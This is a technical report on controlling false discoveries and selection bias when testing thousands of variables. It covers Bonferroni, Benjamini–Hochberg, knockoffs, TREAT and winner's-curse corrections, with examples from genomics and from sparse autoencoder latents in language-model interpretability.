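Economists sometimes collect hundreds of written answers to open questions. An SAE can turn each answer into measurements of about 10,000 concepts. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives the example of an experiment that changes how often 100 of these concepts come up and has no effect on the other 9,900. If a researcher tests every concept at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 5% of the unaffected concepts, or 495, will pass by chance. Even if all 100 real effects also pass, 83% of the 595 findings will be false.

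Statistical methods for limiting false discoveries differ in which error rate they control. Let $S$ be the number of findings and $F$ the number of false ones. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability that $F$ is at least 1. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of $F/S$, where the ratio counts as 0 if there are no findings.

Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical Significance for Genome-Wide Studies*, warn that people often confuse the FDR with the false positive rate, which is the share of *true null hypotheses* that a test rejects. In Carlson's example, the false positive rate is only 5%. Storey and Tibshirani think the FWER makes sense for searches that should turn up one or two real effects, such as early attempts to trace a trait to a region of the genome, because one false lead can waste a lot of time. When hundreds of genes may differ, guarding against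 a single false finding means missing many real ones.

### Ten p-values

The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER by dividing the chosen error rate by the number of tests. With ten tests and an error rate of 0.1, a p-value has to be 0.01 or less to pass. Each true null then has at most a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 10%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. The genome-wide threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ comes from a Bonferroni correction.

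The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$th one with a limit that rises along the list:

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

Here $q$ is the chosen FDR. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then counts that test and all those with smaller p-values as discoveries.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
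|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Bonferroni gives two findings and Benjamini–Hochberg gives six. If the fifth p-value were 0.052, it would exceed its own limit of 0.05 but still count as a finding because the sixth is within its limit.

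The rising limit is easier to understand as a cap on the estimated share of false discoveries. If all ten null hypotheses were true, we would expect 10 × 0.055 = 0.55 p-values at or below 0.055. There are six, so we estimate that 0.55/6, or about 9%, are false discoveries, which is under the 10% target. Adding the seventh would raise the estimate to 2/7, or about 29%.

The difference between the two methods grows with the number of tests. Copying the table a thousand times would give 10,000 tests. The Bonferroni limit would fall to 0.00001, and nothing would pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg estimate at 0.055 would still be about 9% (550/6,000), because it depends on the proportion of small p-values, which copying doesn't change. The procedure would therefore accept 6,000 findings.

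### Estimating how many genes don't differ

The estimate above is pessimistic because it assumes that every test could be a false positive. Storey and Tibshirani reduce this pessimism by estimating the share of null hypotheses that are true, which they write as $\pi_0$. P-values from true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those from real effects cluster near 0. Most p-values above 0.5 therefore come from true nulls, and about as many true nulls should lie below 0.5. This gives the estimate

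$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\text{number of p-values above } 0.5}{0.5\,m}$$

Storey and Tibshirani applied their method to data from breast tumours with a mutation in either BRCA1 or BRCA2, two genes that affect cancer risk. An earlier analysis of 3,226 genes had found 51 that differed between the two kinds of tumour at a threshold of 0.001, then settled on 9 to 11 at a threshold of 0.0001. Storey and Tibshirani estimated that 67% of the genes they tested did not differ, so at least a third, or more than a thousand genes, did. The stricter threshold had kept out false positives but had also excluded nearly all the genes that differed.

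The estimated FDR for all p-values up to a threshold $t$ is then

$$\widehat{\text{FDR}}(t) = \frac{\hat\pi_0\, m\, t}{\text{number of p-values} \le t}$$

A gene's q-value is the smallest estimated FDR of any such list that includes the gene. In the table, two of the ten p-values are above 0.5, so $\hat\pi_0$ is 0.4 and the q-value of the sixth is 0.4 × 0.55/6, or about 0.04. An estimate of $\hat\pi_0$ based on two p-values is unreliable, but with thousands of tests it is fairly stable. The q-value describes the whole list down to that gene. The gene at the bottom of a list with an FDR of 5% is more likely to be a false discovery than the one at the top, and its own chance of being one can be well above 5%.

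Controlling false discoveries requires correct p-values. The same kind of estimate suggested that 78% of genes differed by ancestry, but the processing year could explain those differences.

### Tests that depend on each other

Genes often rise and fall together, and so do latents. Ronge and colleagues counted more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their labels, and a text about coffee may activate many of them at once. Bonferroni doesn't mind, but the proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a version in 2001 that works under any dependence. It divides $q$ by

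$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m$$

which is 2.9 for ten tests and 11.7 for 65,536. In the table, it reduces the six findings to two. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, treat it as a fallback for data with troublesome correlations, and say that the less strict procedures cope with more kinds of dependence than the original proof covered.

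Dependence causes another problem even where the proof holds. Suppose 1,000 latents are exact copies of each other and none of them differs between two groups of texts. All 1,000 p-values are then equal. In 90% of experiments they are above 0.1, and Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% FDR target selects nothing. In the other 10% it selects all 1,000. The FDR is exactly 10% because it is an average over experiments, but the list from any single experiment is either empty or entirely false.

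Permutation accounts for the correlations without a formula for them. In a method by Westfall and Young, the researcher shuffles the group labels, repeats all the tests and records the smallest p-value. After thousands of shuffles, a gene's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was below the gene's original one. Shuffling the labels keeps each sample's values together, so the correlations between genes remain. If 1,000 latents are really ten latents with 100 copies each, the smallest of the 1,000 p-values behaves like the smallest of ten, and the correction is a hundred times milder than Bonferroni's.

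Shuffling can't help when there are very few replicates. In the comparison of five fine-tuned models with five others, no latent in a dictionary of 65,536 would pass Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.1 unless about 5,200 of them separated the two groups perfectly.

### Removing variables before testing them

Running fewer tests makes the correction milder. Many genes are silent in a given tissue, so biologists often remove them before testing. Bourgon and colleagues used data from 79 people with leukaemia, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. They removed the genes that varied least across all 79 people, then tested the rest for differences between those with and without the mutation. This increased the number of findings at an FDR of 0.1 by up to 50%. Removing half the genes at random roughly halved the findings, so the gain depended on which genes were removed.

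Using the same data for filtering and testing is usually valid, and the invented table at the beginning of the report shows why. Column V1 has an overall mean of 6 however we split the six rows into two groups. If the labels are unrelated to the values, all 20 splits are equally likely, both before the filter and among columns that pass it, so the p-value keeps its meaning. Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010) state in *Filtering, FDR and power* that a filter biases the correction unless it removes unaffected genes with equal probability across the whole range of p-values.

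A filter that uses the labels breaks this condition. Suppose a researcher ranks 65,536 latents by their difference between two sets of texts, keeps the top 200, and then corrects for 200 tests. Because those latents were selected for their large differences, many will pass by chance unless the correction counts all 65,536.

A filter that ignores the sample labels can still make the test invalid. For an unaffected gene, passing the filter must give no information about the test result. Bourgon and colleagues describe a filter that sorts the samples into two clusters without looking at the labels, then keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If the clusters happen to match the real groups, this amounts to selecting genes by the test itself. Their second example is an easier mistake to make. The program limma adjusts each gene's variance towards a typical value, and removing low-variance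 genes beforehand distorts its estimate of that value. In a simulation with two samples per group and no real differences, limma then stopped using the genes' own variances and produced too many small p-values.

The most natural way to filter latents is by how many texts activate them. The *RNA-Seq workflow* for DESeq2 makes the equivalent point about genes with few reads, which have almost no chance of reaching significance. If a latent is active in $k$ texts out of two equally large groups, the smallest possible p-value is about $2 \times 0.5^k$, which occurs when all $k$ texts fall in one group. With 10,000 latents and an FWER of 0.05, the Bonferroni limit is 0.000005, so by this rough calculation a latent needs at least 19 active texts to get below it. Removing rarer latents before testing loses no discoveries and raises the limit for the rest.

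### How knockoffs work

If ten correlated latents all respond to praise, each one will differ between good and bad film reviews. The methods described so far can't identify which of them carry information about the review that the others lack. Knockoffs can test this for many variables at once while controlling the FDR.

The researcher first makes a decoy for each latent, a column of artificial values called a knockoff. Swapping any set of latents with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so the decoys must have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals. The researcher makes the decoys without looking at the labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what is in the originals.

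Next, the researcher fits one model that predicts the label from originals and decoys together. Each original $j$ gets a coefficient $\beta_j$ and its decoy gets $\tilde\beta_j$. The knockoff statistic is the difference in their sizes:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If the original latent adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, it is no more useful to the model than its decoy, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. A latent that does add information tends to have a large positive $W_j$.

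This symmetry gives a count of false positives. About as many useless latents should have statistics above $t$ as below $-t$, so the number below $-t$ estimates the number of false findings above $t$. The researcher picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

and selects all latents with $W_j \ge t$. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method at $q = 0.1$ selects either nothing or at least ten latents.

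### 129 latents for film reviews

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. Making decoys requires estimating the correlations between all pairs of latents, which is unreliable when latents outnumber sentences. Enkhbayar therefore kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, a filter that ignores the labels. With a target FDR of 0.1, the method selected 129 of them. The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

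Using a method with a known error rate improves on picking latents by eye, but several of the paper's claims are stronger than its results.

The first problem is that the paper draws its decoys from a normal distribution that matches the latents' averages and correlations, although it says that its guarantee doesn't assume normality. Latents aren't normally distributed, because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest statistic was active on only 5.2% of sentences, while its decoy has a non-zero value on every sentence and a negative one on many. Swapping the two would therefore change the joint distribution. Nobody knows how much this changes the error rate here, but one could estimate it by inventing labels that depend on 50 chosen latents, running the whole procedure many times and counting how many other latents it selects.

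Even with perfect decoys, the guarantee limits only the average share of false positives over repeated experiments. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but this particular list could be 5% or 25% false.

The other 383 latents are not necessarily noise. A latent can miss the threshold because its effect is small or because another latent carries the same information, and it may still track sentiment well. Enkhbayar's method of making decoys makes such misses more likely. If even two latents are nearly identical, the formula forces *all* the decoys to resemble their originals closely, which makes it hard to distinguish useful latents from their decoys in the model. Some useful latents do seem to have been left out. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Useless latents should split about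 evenly, which leaves an excess of at least 152 positive ones, or 30% of the total. If the decoys are good enough for this calculation to be valid, the true number of useful latents is probably at least 152, more than the 129 selected.

Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative statistics, which go down to −0.445, as a sign that some latents are "actively misleading". But the method assumes that useless latents have negative statistics about half the time. The selection threshold was 0.158, and for 129 latents to pass at $q = 0.1$, at most 11 could have a statistic of −0.158 or below. The method uses the number of these negative latents to estimate how many of the 129 are false positives, and their negative statistics need no other explanation.

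The paper reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the statistics of selected and unselected latents as further evidence of a "large and meaningful separation". But splitting any list at a threshold will produce such a gap. By the same formula, the top quarter of random draws from a normal distribution differs from the rest by a d of about 2.7.

Finally, the 512 latents are the most active 1.6% of the dictionary. Seven of the ten with the highest statistics were active on more than half of all sentences, so they are unlikely to represent anything as specific as praise for an actor. The study's results don't cover the rarer latents, which are usually the ones people can interpret.

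### Allowing a few false findings

Carlson (revised September 2026) uses a different method that can handle more variables than texts. It represents each text as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every latent that is active on at least one of the text's tokens. The researcher then tests whether the share of texts with a 1 differs between, say, a treatment group and a control group.

Carlson controls the probability of making $k$ or more false findings, rather than the FDR. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary FWER. With $k = 5$ and an error rate of 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance of five or more false findings. Unlike the FDR, this limits the number of errors in a single list.

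To set the threshold, Carlson simulates what the test statistics would look like if nothing differed. In an experiment with two equal groups, let $X_{ij}$ be 2 if text $i$ is in the treatment group and activates latent $j$, −2 if it is in the control group and activates the latent, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values estimates the difference between the two groups. The simulated statistics are

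$$S^B = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\,(X_i - \bar X)$$

where $X_i$ is the whole row of values for text $i$, $\bar X$ is the average row, and $\xi_i$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0. Multiplying a whole row by one random number removes any consistent difference between the groups but keeps the correlations between latents. The researcher divides each statistic by its standard deviation, so that common latents don't dominate, and records the $k$th largest in absolute value. After many repetitions, the threshold is the value that this $k$th largest statistic exceeds only 5% of the time.

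Carlson proves that the method works as the number of texts grows without limit, even if the number of latents grows much faster. But the proof requires $k^8 \log^5(pn)/n$ to approach zero, where $n$ is the number of texts and $p$ the number of latents. In Carlson's first application, this quantity is above 1,000 for $k = 1$ and 390,625 times larger for $k = 5$, so the theorem gives little assurance at that sample size. A placebo test is more convincing. The researcher randomly assigns the texts to two fake groups and counts the findings, all of which must be false. In one application, Carlson could raise $k$ to more than 1,700 before the placebo tests produced more findings than they should.

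The main applications reanalyze three published economics studies, one of which supplied two experiments. Carlson used an SAE for a model in Google's Gemma family and set aside some of the texts to check the labels that a language model wrote for the latents. The last column below divides the four false findings that the method allows by the number of findings. If the guarantee holds, the chance that the false share exceeds the value in that column is at most 5% in each experiment.

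| Experiment | Texts | Latents tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 | Largest false share, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 | 2.5% |
| Reading news about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 | 24% |
| Explaining a political choice | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Writing emails with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 | 3% |

In the first experiment, Andre and colleagues showed some US households an expert's explanation that blamed inflation on demand that had built up during the pandemic. The next day, the households explained inflation in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 16 types of explanation and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points, while mentions of an energy crisis fell by 7.9. Carlson's analysis recovered the first result, with a similar rise for a latent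 that responds to words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending". It qualified the second, because several latents about the war in Ukraine and about international actors became less common, but none specifically about energy did. Latents for greed and for Joe Biden taking office became more common, which the original 16 categories had missed. Carlson suggests that reading about one domestic cause strengthened people's belief in others.

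Bursztyn and colleagues asked people why someone might join a campaign against defunding the police. Some respondents learned that the person had joined after reading an article on the subject, and others that the person had joined before reading it. The researchers counted phrases and found more words like "article" and "convincing" in the first group's answers. The latents showed the same pattern, along with more mentions of academic credentials and of being persuaded, two themes the researchers had needed additional experiments to examine.

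Noy and Zhang found that access to ChatGPT made professionals 40% faster at writing tasks and raised their grades by 18%. Carlson's analysis of the emails from that study suggests some reasons for the better grades. Emails from the ChatGPT group contained more reassuring and empathetic language and fewer exclamation marks. They were also much more likely to include the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

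These results are more persuasive than those of most contrastive searches because the experimenters assigned people to groups at random, so topic or writing style can't differ in advance as it did between worked solutions and web text. But the number of findings overstates how much they add. Three latents responded to that one email phrase, and one of the three findings from the news experiment at $k = 1$ was the word "a" or "an" before "result". The method controls errors about latents, but not about the interpretations that connect them. Carlson's suggestion that the expert's account shifted people from global to domestic explanations is reasonable, but no test in the paper addresses it directly.

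The table also shows that accounting for correlations can make little difference. In the first experiment, plain Bonferroni gave 97 findings and Carlson's method at $k = 1$ gave 106. In the news experiment, both methods gave the same three findings. Allowing four errors made a much bigger difference.

Researchers who prefer to limit the *share* of false findings can adapt the method. To have 95% confidence that no more than 10% are false, they could add the 13 next-strongest latents to the 162 in the first experiment, since 17 errors out of 175 is still under 10%. In the news experiment, four possible errors out of 17 already exceed 10%, so they could not report any latents.

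### When almost every latent differs

Carlson had between 138 and 879 texts, because each one came from a person in an experiment. A researcher comparing two chatbots can generate a million answers from each. Suppose a latent is active in 10% of one chatbot's answers and 10.5% of the other's. With 1,000 answers from each, the difference is only 0.4 standard errors. With a million, it is nearly 12 standard errors, which would remain significant after any of the corrections above.

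Two models with different training probably differ at least slightly on almost every latent, so with enough text almost every latent will become significant. A list of 60,000 latents that all differ a little is useless, and controlling the FDR won't shorten it because the differences are real.

Large differences in gene activity between tissues raise the same problem. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a guide to the program edgeR, compares cells from pregnant and lactating mice and finds more than 5,000 significant genes. Many researchers shorten such lists by also requiring a minimum fold change. But a gene's measured fold change may exceed the minimum only by chance, especially if the gene has few reads. *edgeR v4* warns that combining the two cut-offs favours weakly expressed genes and can fail to control the FDR.

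McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, build the minimum into the null hypothesis instead. An ordinary test asks whether the true difference $\beta$ is zero. TREAT uses the null hypothesis

$$H_0: |\beta| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest difference that would matter. To be cautious, it calculates the p-value as if the true difference were right at the edge of this range. If $x$ is the measured difference and $s$ its standard error, *Topconfects*, a later method based on TREAT, writes the p-value as

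$$p = P\!\left(T > \frac{|x| - \tau}{s}\right) + P\!\left(T > \frac{|x| + \tau}{s}\right)$$

where $T$ follows a t-distribution. With $\tau = 0$, this is the ordinary two-sided test. DESeq2 has a similar option, and the *RNA-Seq workflow* uses it to look for genes whose activity at least doubles or halves.

The next table applies the formula to two invented latents, with a minimum difference of 2 percentage points.

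| Share of texts where the latent is active | Texts per group | Ordinary p-value | p-value for more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10.5% | 1,000 | 0.7 | above 0.5 |
| 10% and 10.5% | 1,000,000 | below $10^{-30}$ | above 0.5 |
| 10% and 14% | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| 10% and 14% | 10,000 | below $10^{-17}$ | 0.000006 |

With more data, the small difference becomes significant in the ordinary test, but not in the test of whether it exceeds 2 points. For the larger difference, 1,000 texts are enough to show that it exists, but not that it exceeds 2 points.

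McCarthy and Smyth tested TREAT on simulated experiments with 15,000 genes and two samples per group, in which about 4% of genes changed by more than 1.5-fold. They measured how often each method would rank a gene with a large change above one without. TREAT did so 99.7% of the time and the ordinary t-test 95.3%. On real data from a quality-control experiment, the figures were 98.3% and 78.5%. Simply ranking genes by their measured fold change did almost as well as TREAT, scoring 99.7% on the simulated data and 98.2% on the real data. Contrastive selection, which ranks latents by their difference, may therefore put them in a reasonable order, but it doesn't include a way to decide where to cut off the list. Ranking by difference alone may also work less well for latents than for genes, because the precision of latents' differences varies with how often they are active.

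*Topconfects* removes the need to choose $\tau$ in advance. For each gene, it finds the largest $\tau$ at which the gene would still be significant, then ranks the genes by this value. With a large sample and a single test at 0.05, the value is about the measured difference minus 1.6 standard errors, or somewhat less if the difference is barely significant. A latent with a difference of 8 points and a standard error of 4 gets about 0.8, so it ranks below one with a difference of 4 points and a standard error of 1, which gets about 2.4.

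The minimum change still has to be set as either a ratio or a number of percentage points. Biologists use ratios, but a latent that goes from one text in a million to four has quadrupled and is still too rare to matter for most purposes. A minimum in percentage points can hide important changes in rare latents. If a latent tracks instructions for making weapons, a minimum of 2 points would miss a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of answers, which is only 0.09 points.

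## Winner's curse and reusing the same data

A latent that passes a strict test probably differs between the two sets of texts, but its measured difference is likely to be too large. Noise raises some estimates and lowers others, and more of the raised ones pass the threshold. Geneticists call this bias the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

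### How large the bias is

Let $Z$ be an estimate divided by its standard error, and suppose that it varies normally around the true standardised effect $\mu$ with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers report the estimate only if $Z$ is above a threshold $c$. Write $\varphi$ for the density of the standard normal distribution, $1 - \Phi(x)$ for the probability of exceeding $x$, and $u = Z - \mu$ for the noise. The average reported value is then

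$$E[Z \mid Z > c] = \mu + \frac{\int_{c-\mu}^{\infty} u\,\varphi(u)\,du}{1 - \Phi(c-\mu)} = \mu + \frac{\varphi(c-\mu)}{1 - \Phi(c-\mu)}$$

The integral simplifies because the derivative of $\varphi(u)$ is $-u\,\varphi(u)$. The last term is the bias, which is large when the true effect is well below the threshold and close to zero when it is well above.

A genetic variant with $\mu = 2$ passes the genome-wide threshold, a $c$ of about 5.45, only if noise raises its score by at least 3.45 standard errors. This happens about 3 times in 10,000. When the variant does pass, its average score is 5.7, almost three times the true value.

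If a latent has a true Cohen's d of 0.2 and each group has $n$ texts, the standard error of the estimated d is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. The next table shows what happens if a researcher keeps only latents with a z-score above 4.

| Texts per group | True standardised effect | Chance of passing | Average measured d among latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.61 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 12% | 0.32 |
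| 1,000 | 4.5 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 14.1 | nearly 100% | 0.20 |

With 100 texts per group, a latent passes only if its measured d is at least 0.57, so any weak latent that passes looks far stronger than it is. Each weak latent has about a 0.5% chance of passing, so about 49 out of 10,000 would pass.

Ranking latents causes the same bias even without a threshold. If none of 65,536 independent latents differed between the groups, the top-ranked one would still have a z-score of about 4.3 on average. With 100 texts per group, that corresponds to a d of 0.6.

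Zhou and Wright (2015), in *The projack*, give an example from a study of psoriasis. The researchers compared about 2,750 people, then retested ten of the most significant variants in 10,000 others. All ten odds ratios moved closer to 1. The odds ratio for a variant near the gene SMARCA4, with a z-score of 4.2, fell from 1.37 to 1.09. The odds ratio for the strongest variant, near HLA-B, with a z-score of 15.3, fell only from 2.79 to 2.64, because that variant would have ranked first even if chance had lowered its estimate.

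Inflated estimates also lead researchers to plan replications that are too small. Someone who believes that d is 0.6 will calculate that 44 texts per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 threshold. If the true d is 0.2, the chance is about 16%, so the replication will probably fail even though the latent differs between the groups.

### Replication in 100 genetic papers

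Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured how many failed replications this bias can explain. They collected 332 genome-wide papers on quantitative traits, such as height, that had tried to replicate their own results. Only 100 had a suitable design and reported enough detail, and together these covered replication attempts for 1,652 independent variants.

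Based on the original effect sizes, 1,498 of the variants should have reached a p-value of 0.05 in the second sample, but only 793 did. After correcting the effect sizes for the winner's curse, Palmer and Pe'er expected 888, so the bias accounted for most of the shortfall.

The remaining gap was too large to be chance, but it disappeared in the 39 papers that also used people of the same continental ancestry in both samples and reported how many people had data for each variant. In those papers, the correction predicted that 458 of 707 variants would replicate, and 457 did. Many of the other papers gave only the maximum sample size, which made their replications look more powerful than they were.

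That agreement is impressive because the prediction did not use the replication results. It also shows that a failure rate of about 35% can be normal for a field whose findings are mostly real, when follow-up samples are small. But the 39 papers are only 12% of the original 332, and Palmer and Pe’er acknowledge that their two conditions may be proxies for some other difference between papers.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, reanalysed the same 100 papers and put more of the blame on confounding. In their model, a variant's apparent effect in each study is the sum of a genetic effect, which both studies share, and a confounding effect specific to that study. Across variants, these have variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$. If both studies have $N$ participants and a variant scores $x$ in the first, its expected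 score in the second is

$$E[Z_2 \mid Z_1 = x] = \frac{N\sigma_g^2}{N\sigma_g^2 + N\sigma_c^2 + 1}\; x$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from sampling noise. If there is no confounding and $N\sigma_g^2 = 1$, the expected score in the second study is half the score in the first. With 100 times as many participants in both studies, it rises to 99%. If confounding is as variable as the genetic effects, the expected score is a third of the first with the original number of participants, and adding more cannot raise it above half.

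Zou and colleagues counted 726 variants as replicated, requiring the effect to have the same direction in both samples. Their correction for the winner's curse alone predicted 973 replications, and allowing for confounding lowered the prediction to 762. The agreement between 762 and 726 is weaker evidence than Palmer and Pe'er's match, because Zou and colleagues estimated the confounding partly from the replication results they wanted to explain.

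Some individual studies fit Palmer and Pe'er's explanation well. In a study of height in African American women, only 18% of variants replicated, whereas 56% would be expected from the winner's curse alone. A study of diet combined three groups, two all female and one all male, that had filled in different questionnaires. In the model, confounding accounted for 69% of the variation in that study's effects. Among 21 studies with at least 20,000 people each, replication rates ranged from 13% to 94%, and whether the two samples matched in ancestry did not explain the differences. This fits poorly with their explanation, though 21 studies is a small sample.

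### Correcting an estimate without new data

Geneticists can't always afford a second sample, so statisticians have developed ways to remove the bias by calculation. Conditional likelihood is the most direct. It chooses the $\mu$ that makes the observed score most probable given that the score passed the threshold:

$$L_c(\mu) = \frac{\varphi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(\mu - c) + \Phi(-\mu - c)}$$

The denominator is the probability of passing in either direction. In practice, this means inverting the bias formula. At the genome-wide threshold, an observed score of 7 becomes 6.8, 6 becomes 4.6, and 5.7 becomes about 2. The corrected estimate can more than double when the observed score rises by 0.3, a difference well within the noise.

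Conditional likelihood treats each variant alone. Shrinkage methods use the scores of all the variants to decide how far to pull each one towards zero. The empirical Bayes version relies on a result called Tweedie's formula:

$$\hat\mu = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the density of all the observed scores. If the density falls steeply around a high score, many more variants lie just below it than just above, so the score probably belongs to a weaker variant that got lucky. For example, if the true effects are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the formula halves every score. The difficulty is that very few variants have extreme scores, so the slope is hardest to estimate for the variants that researchers care about most. A simpler shrinkage method adjusts the p-values by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and converts them back into z-scores.

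The bootstrap estimates the bias from selection by repeating the selection on simulated data. The researcher draws a simulated score for each variant from a normal distribution centred on its observed score, then ranks the variants by simulated score. The variant that ranks first does so partly because of simulated noise, so the amount by which its simulated score exceeds its observed score estimates the bias at the top of the list. Repeating this for every rank and smoothing the results gives a correction to subtract from the observed scores.

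Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, compared these methods on simulated studies of a million variants and on UK Biobank data. They divided the Biobank participants at random, used one half for discovery and treated the estimates from the other half as the truth. Conditional likelihood often gave larger errors than no correction, especially in large samples, because it overcorrected variants close to the threshold. Their version of the bootstrap reduced the typical error by an average of 15% across eight simulated settings, and the mean squared error by about 40% for body mass index and height. The shrinkage methods performed so similarly that Forde and colleagues don't name a best one.

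None of the methods is reliable when there are few independent signals. In one half of the data on type 2 diabetes, 31 variants were significant, but they represented only about two independent signals, and every correction made the estimates worse. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent signals before using the empirical Bayes, Benjamini–Hochberg or bootstrap corrections. Carlson's experiment with news about inflation produced between 3 and 17 latents, too few for these corrections.

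Zhou and Wright's method instead holds out a fifth or a tenth of the samples, ranks the variables on the rest, and estimates the effect at each rank from the held-out samples. It averages the results over many random splits. In their simulations, the estimates were nearly unbiased, and the method remained useful with as few as ten samples, provided the data were not highly skewed. Latent activations are usually highly skewed, since most are zero and a few are large.

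If more texts are available, measuring the chosen latents on them is simpler and safer than any correction. The researcher should then report only the new estimate. Palmer and Pe'er point out that many genetic studies average the discovery and replication results, which brings back part of the bias. For the latent with a true d of 0.2, averaging 100 old texts per group with 100 new ones would give an estimate of about 0.4.

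### Clusters that create their own differences

The winner's curse distorts the size of an effect, but reusing data can also make an effect appear where none exists. In single-cell biology, researchers often begin without knowing what types of cell they have. They use a program to sort the cells into clusters with similar gene activity, then test which genes differ between the clusters. This is double dipping, because they use the same counts to form the hypothesis and to test it.

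Suppose 100 cells are all of one type and a gene's activity varies normally among them. A program that splits the cells at the gene's median activity puts the 50 highest in one cluster and the 50 lowest in the other. The cluster averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations, while the spread within each cluster is only 0.6 standard deviations. A t-test gives a t-statistic of about 13 and a p-value below $10^{-20}$. With 10,000 cells, the t-statistic rises to about 130, so a larger sample makes the false result more convincing.

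Setting aside half of the cells doesn't help either. To test the second half, the researcher must first assign those cells to clusters, and can only do that using their gene activity. The cells assigned to the "high" cluster will therefore have high values again.

Count splitting solves this by dividing each count rather than the set of cells. Every RNA copy that the machine counted goes into a training table with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise into a test table. If the original count follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\Lambda$, then

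$$X_{\text{train}} \sim \text{Poisson}(\varepsilon\Lambda), \qquad X_{\text{test}} \sim \text{Poisson}\bigl((1-\varepsilon)\Lambda\bigr)$$

and the two parts are independent. The researcher finds clusters in the training table and compares the same cells in the test table. Among cells of one type with the same $\Lambda$, a high training count says nothing about the test count, so the false difference disappears. Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. If $\Lambda$ itself has variance $V$ across the cells, the two parts have a covariance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)V$, and the clusters will differ in the test table too. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether $V$ reflects biology or laboratory noise.

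Data thinning extends the idea to other distributions. A normal measurement $X$ with known variance $\sigma^2$ splits into

$$X_1 = \varepsilon X + W, \qquad X_2 = X - X_1$$

where $W$ is artificial noise with mean 0 and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$. The added noise exactly cancels the correlation between the two parts. If the researcher assumes too small a variance, some correlation remains, and so does some of the double dipping.

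Selective inference uses the whole dataset and adjusts the p-value by comparing the result only with datasets that would have led to the same choice of test. For example, a researcher might test a latent because its z-score is above 4, and the score might be 4.2. If there is no real difference, the probability of a score above 4.2 is about 1 in 75,000. Among scores above 4, the probability is 42%, so the selective p-value is 0.42. A score of 5 would have a selective p-value of 0.009. For clusters, the calculation has to cover every dataset that the algorithm would have divided in the same way, which is practical only for some clustering methods.

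Clustering documents by their latents and then testing which latents differ between the clusters repeats the biologists' mistake. Latent activations follow neither a Poisson nor a normal distribution, so the standard ways of splitting them don't apply directly. A rough substitute would be to cluster the documents using their odd-numbered paragraphs and test the latents on the even-numbered ones. This would work to the extent that chance fluctuations in neighbouring paragraphs are independent.

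### Tuning and testing on the same prompts

Double dipping is more common in interpretability when researchers choose a layer, a latent or a steering strength. Suppose someone tries ten layers and five strengths on 100 prompts and reports the best of the 50 combinations. If every combination really works on half of all prompts, and the results are independent, the best one will appear to work on about 61%. With 10,000 prompts, it will appear to work on about 51%. In both cases, it would work on about 50% of new prompts.

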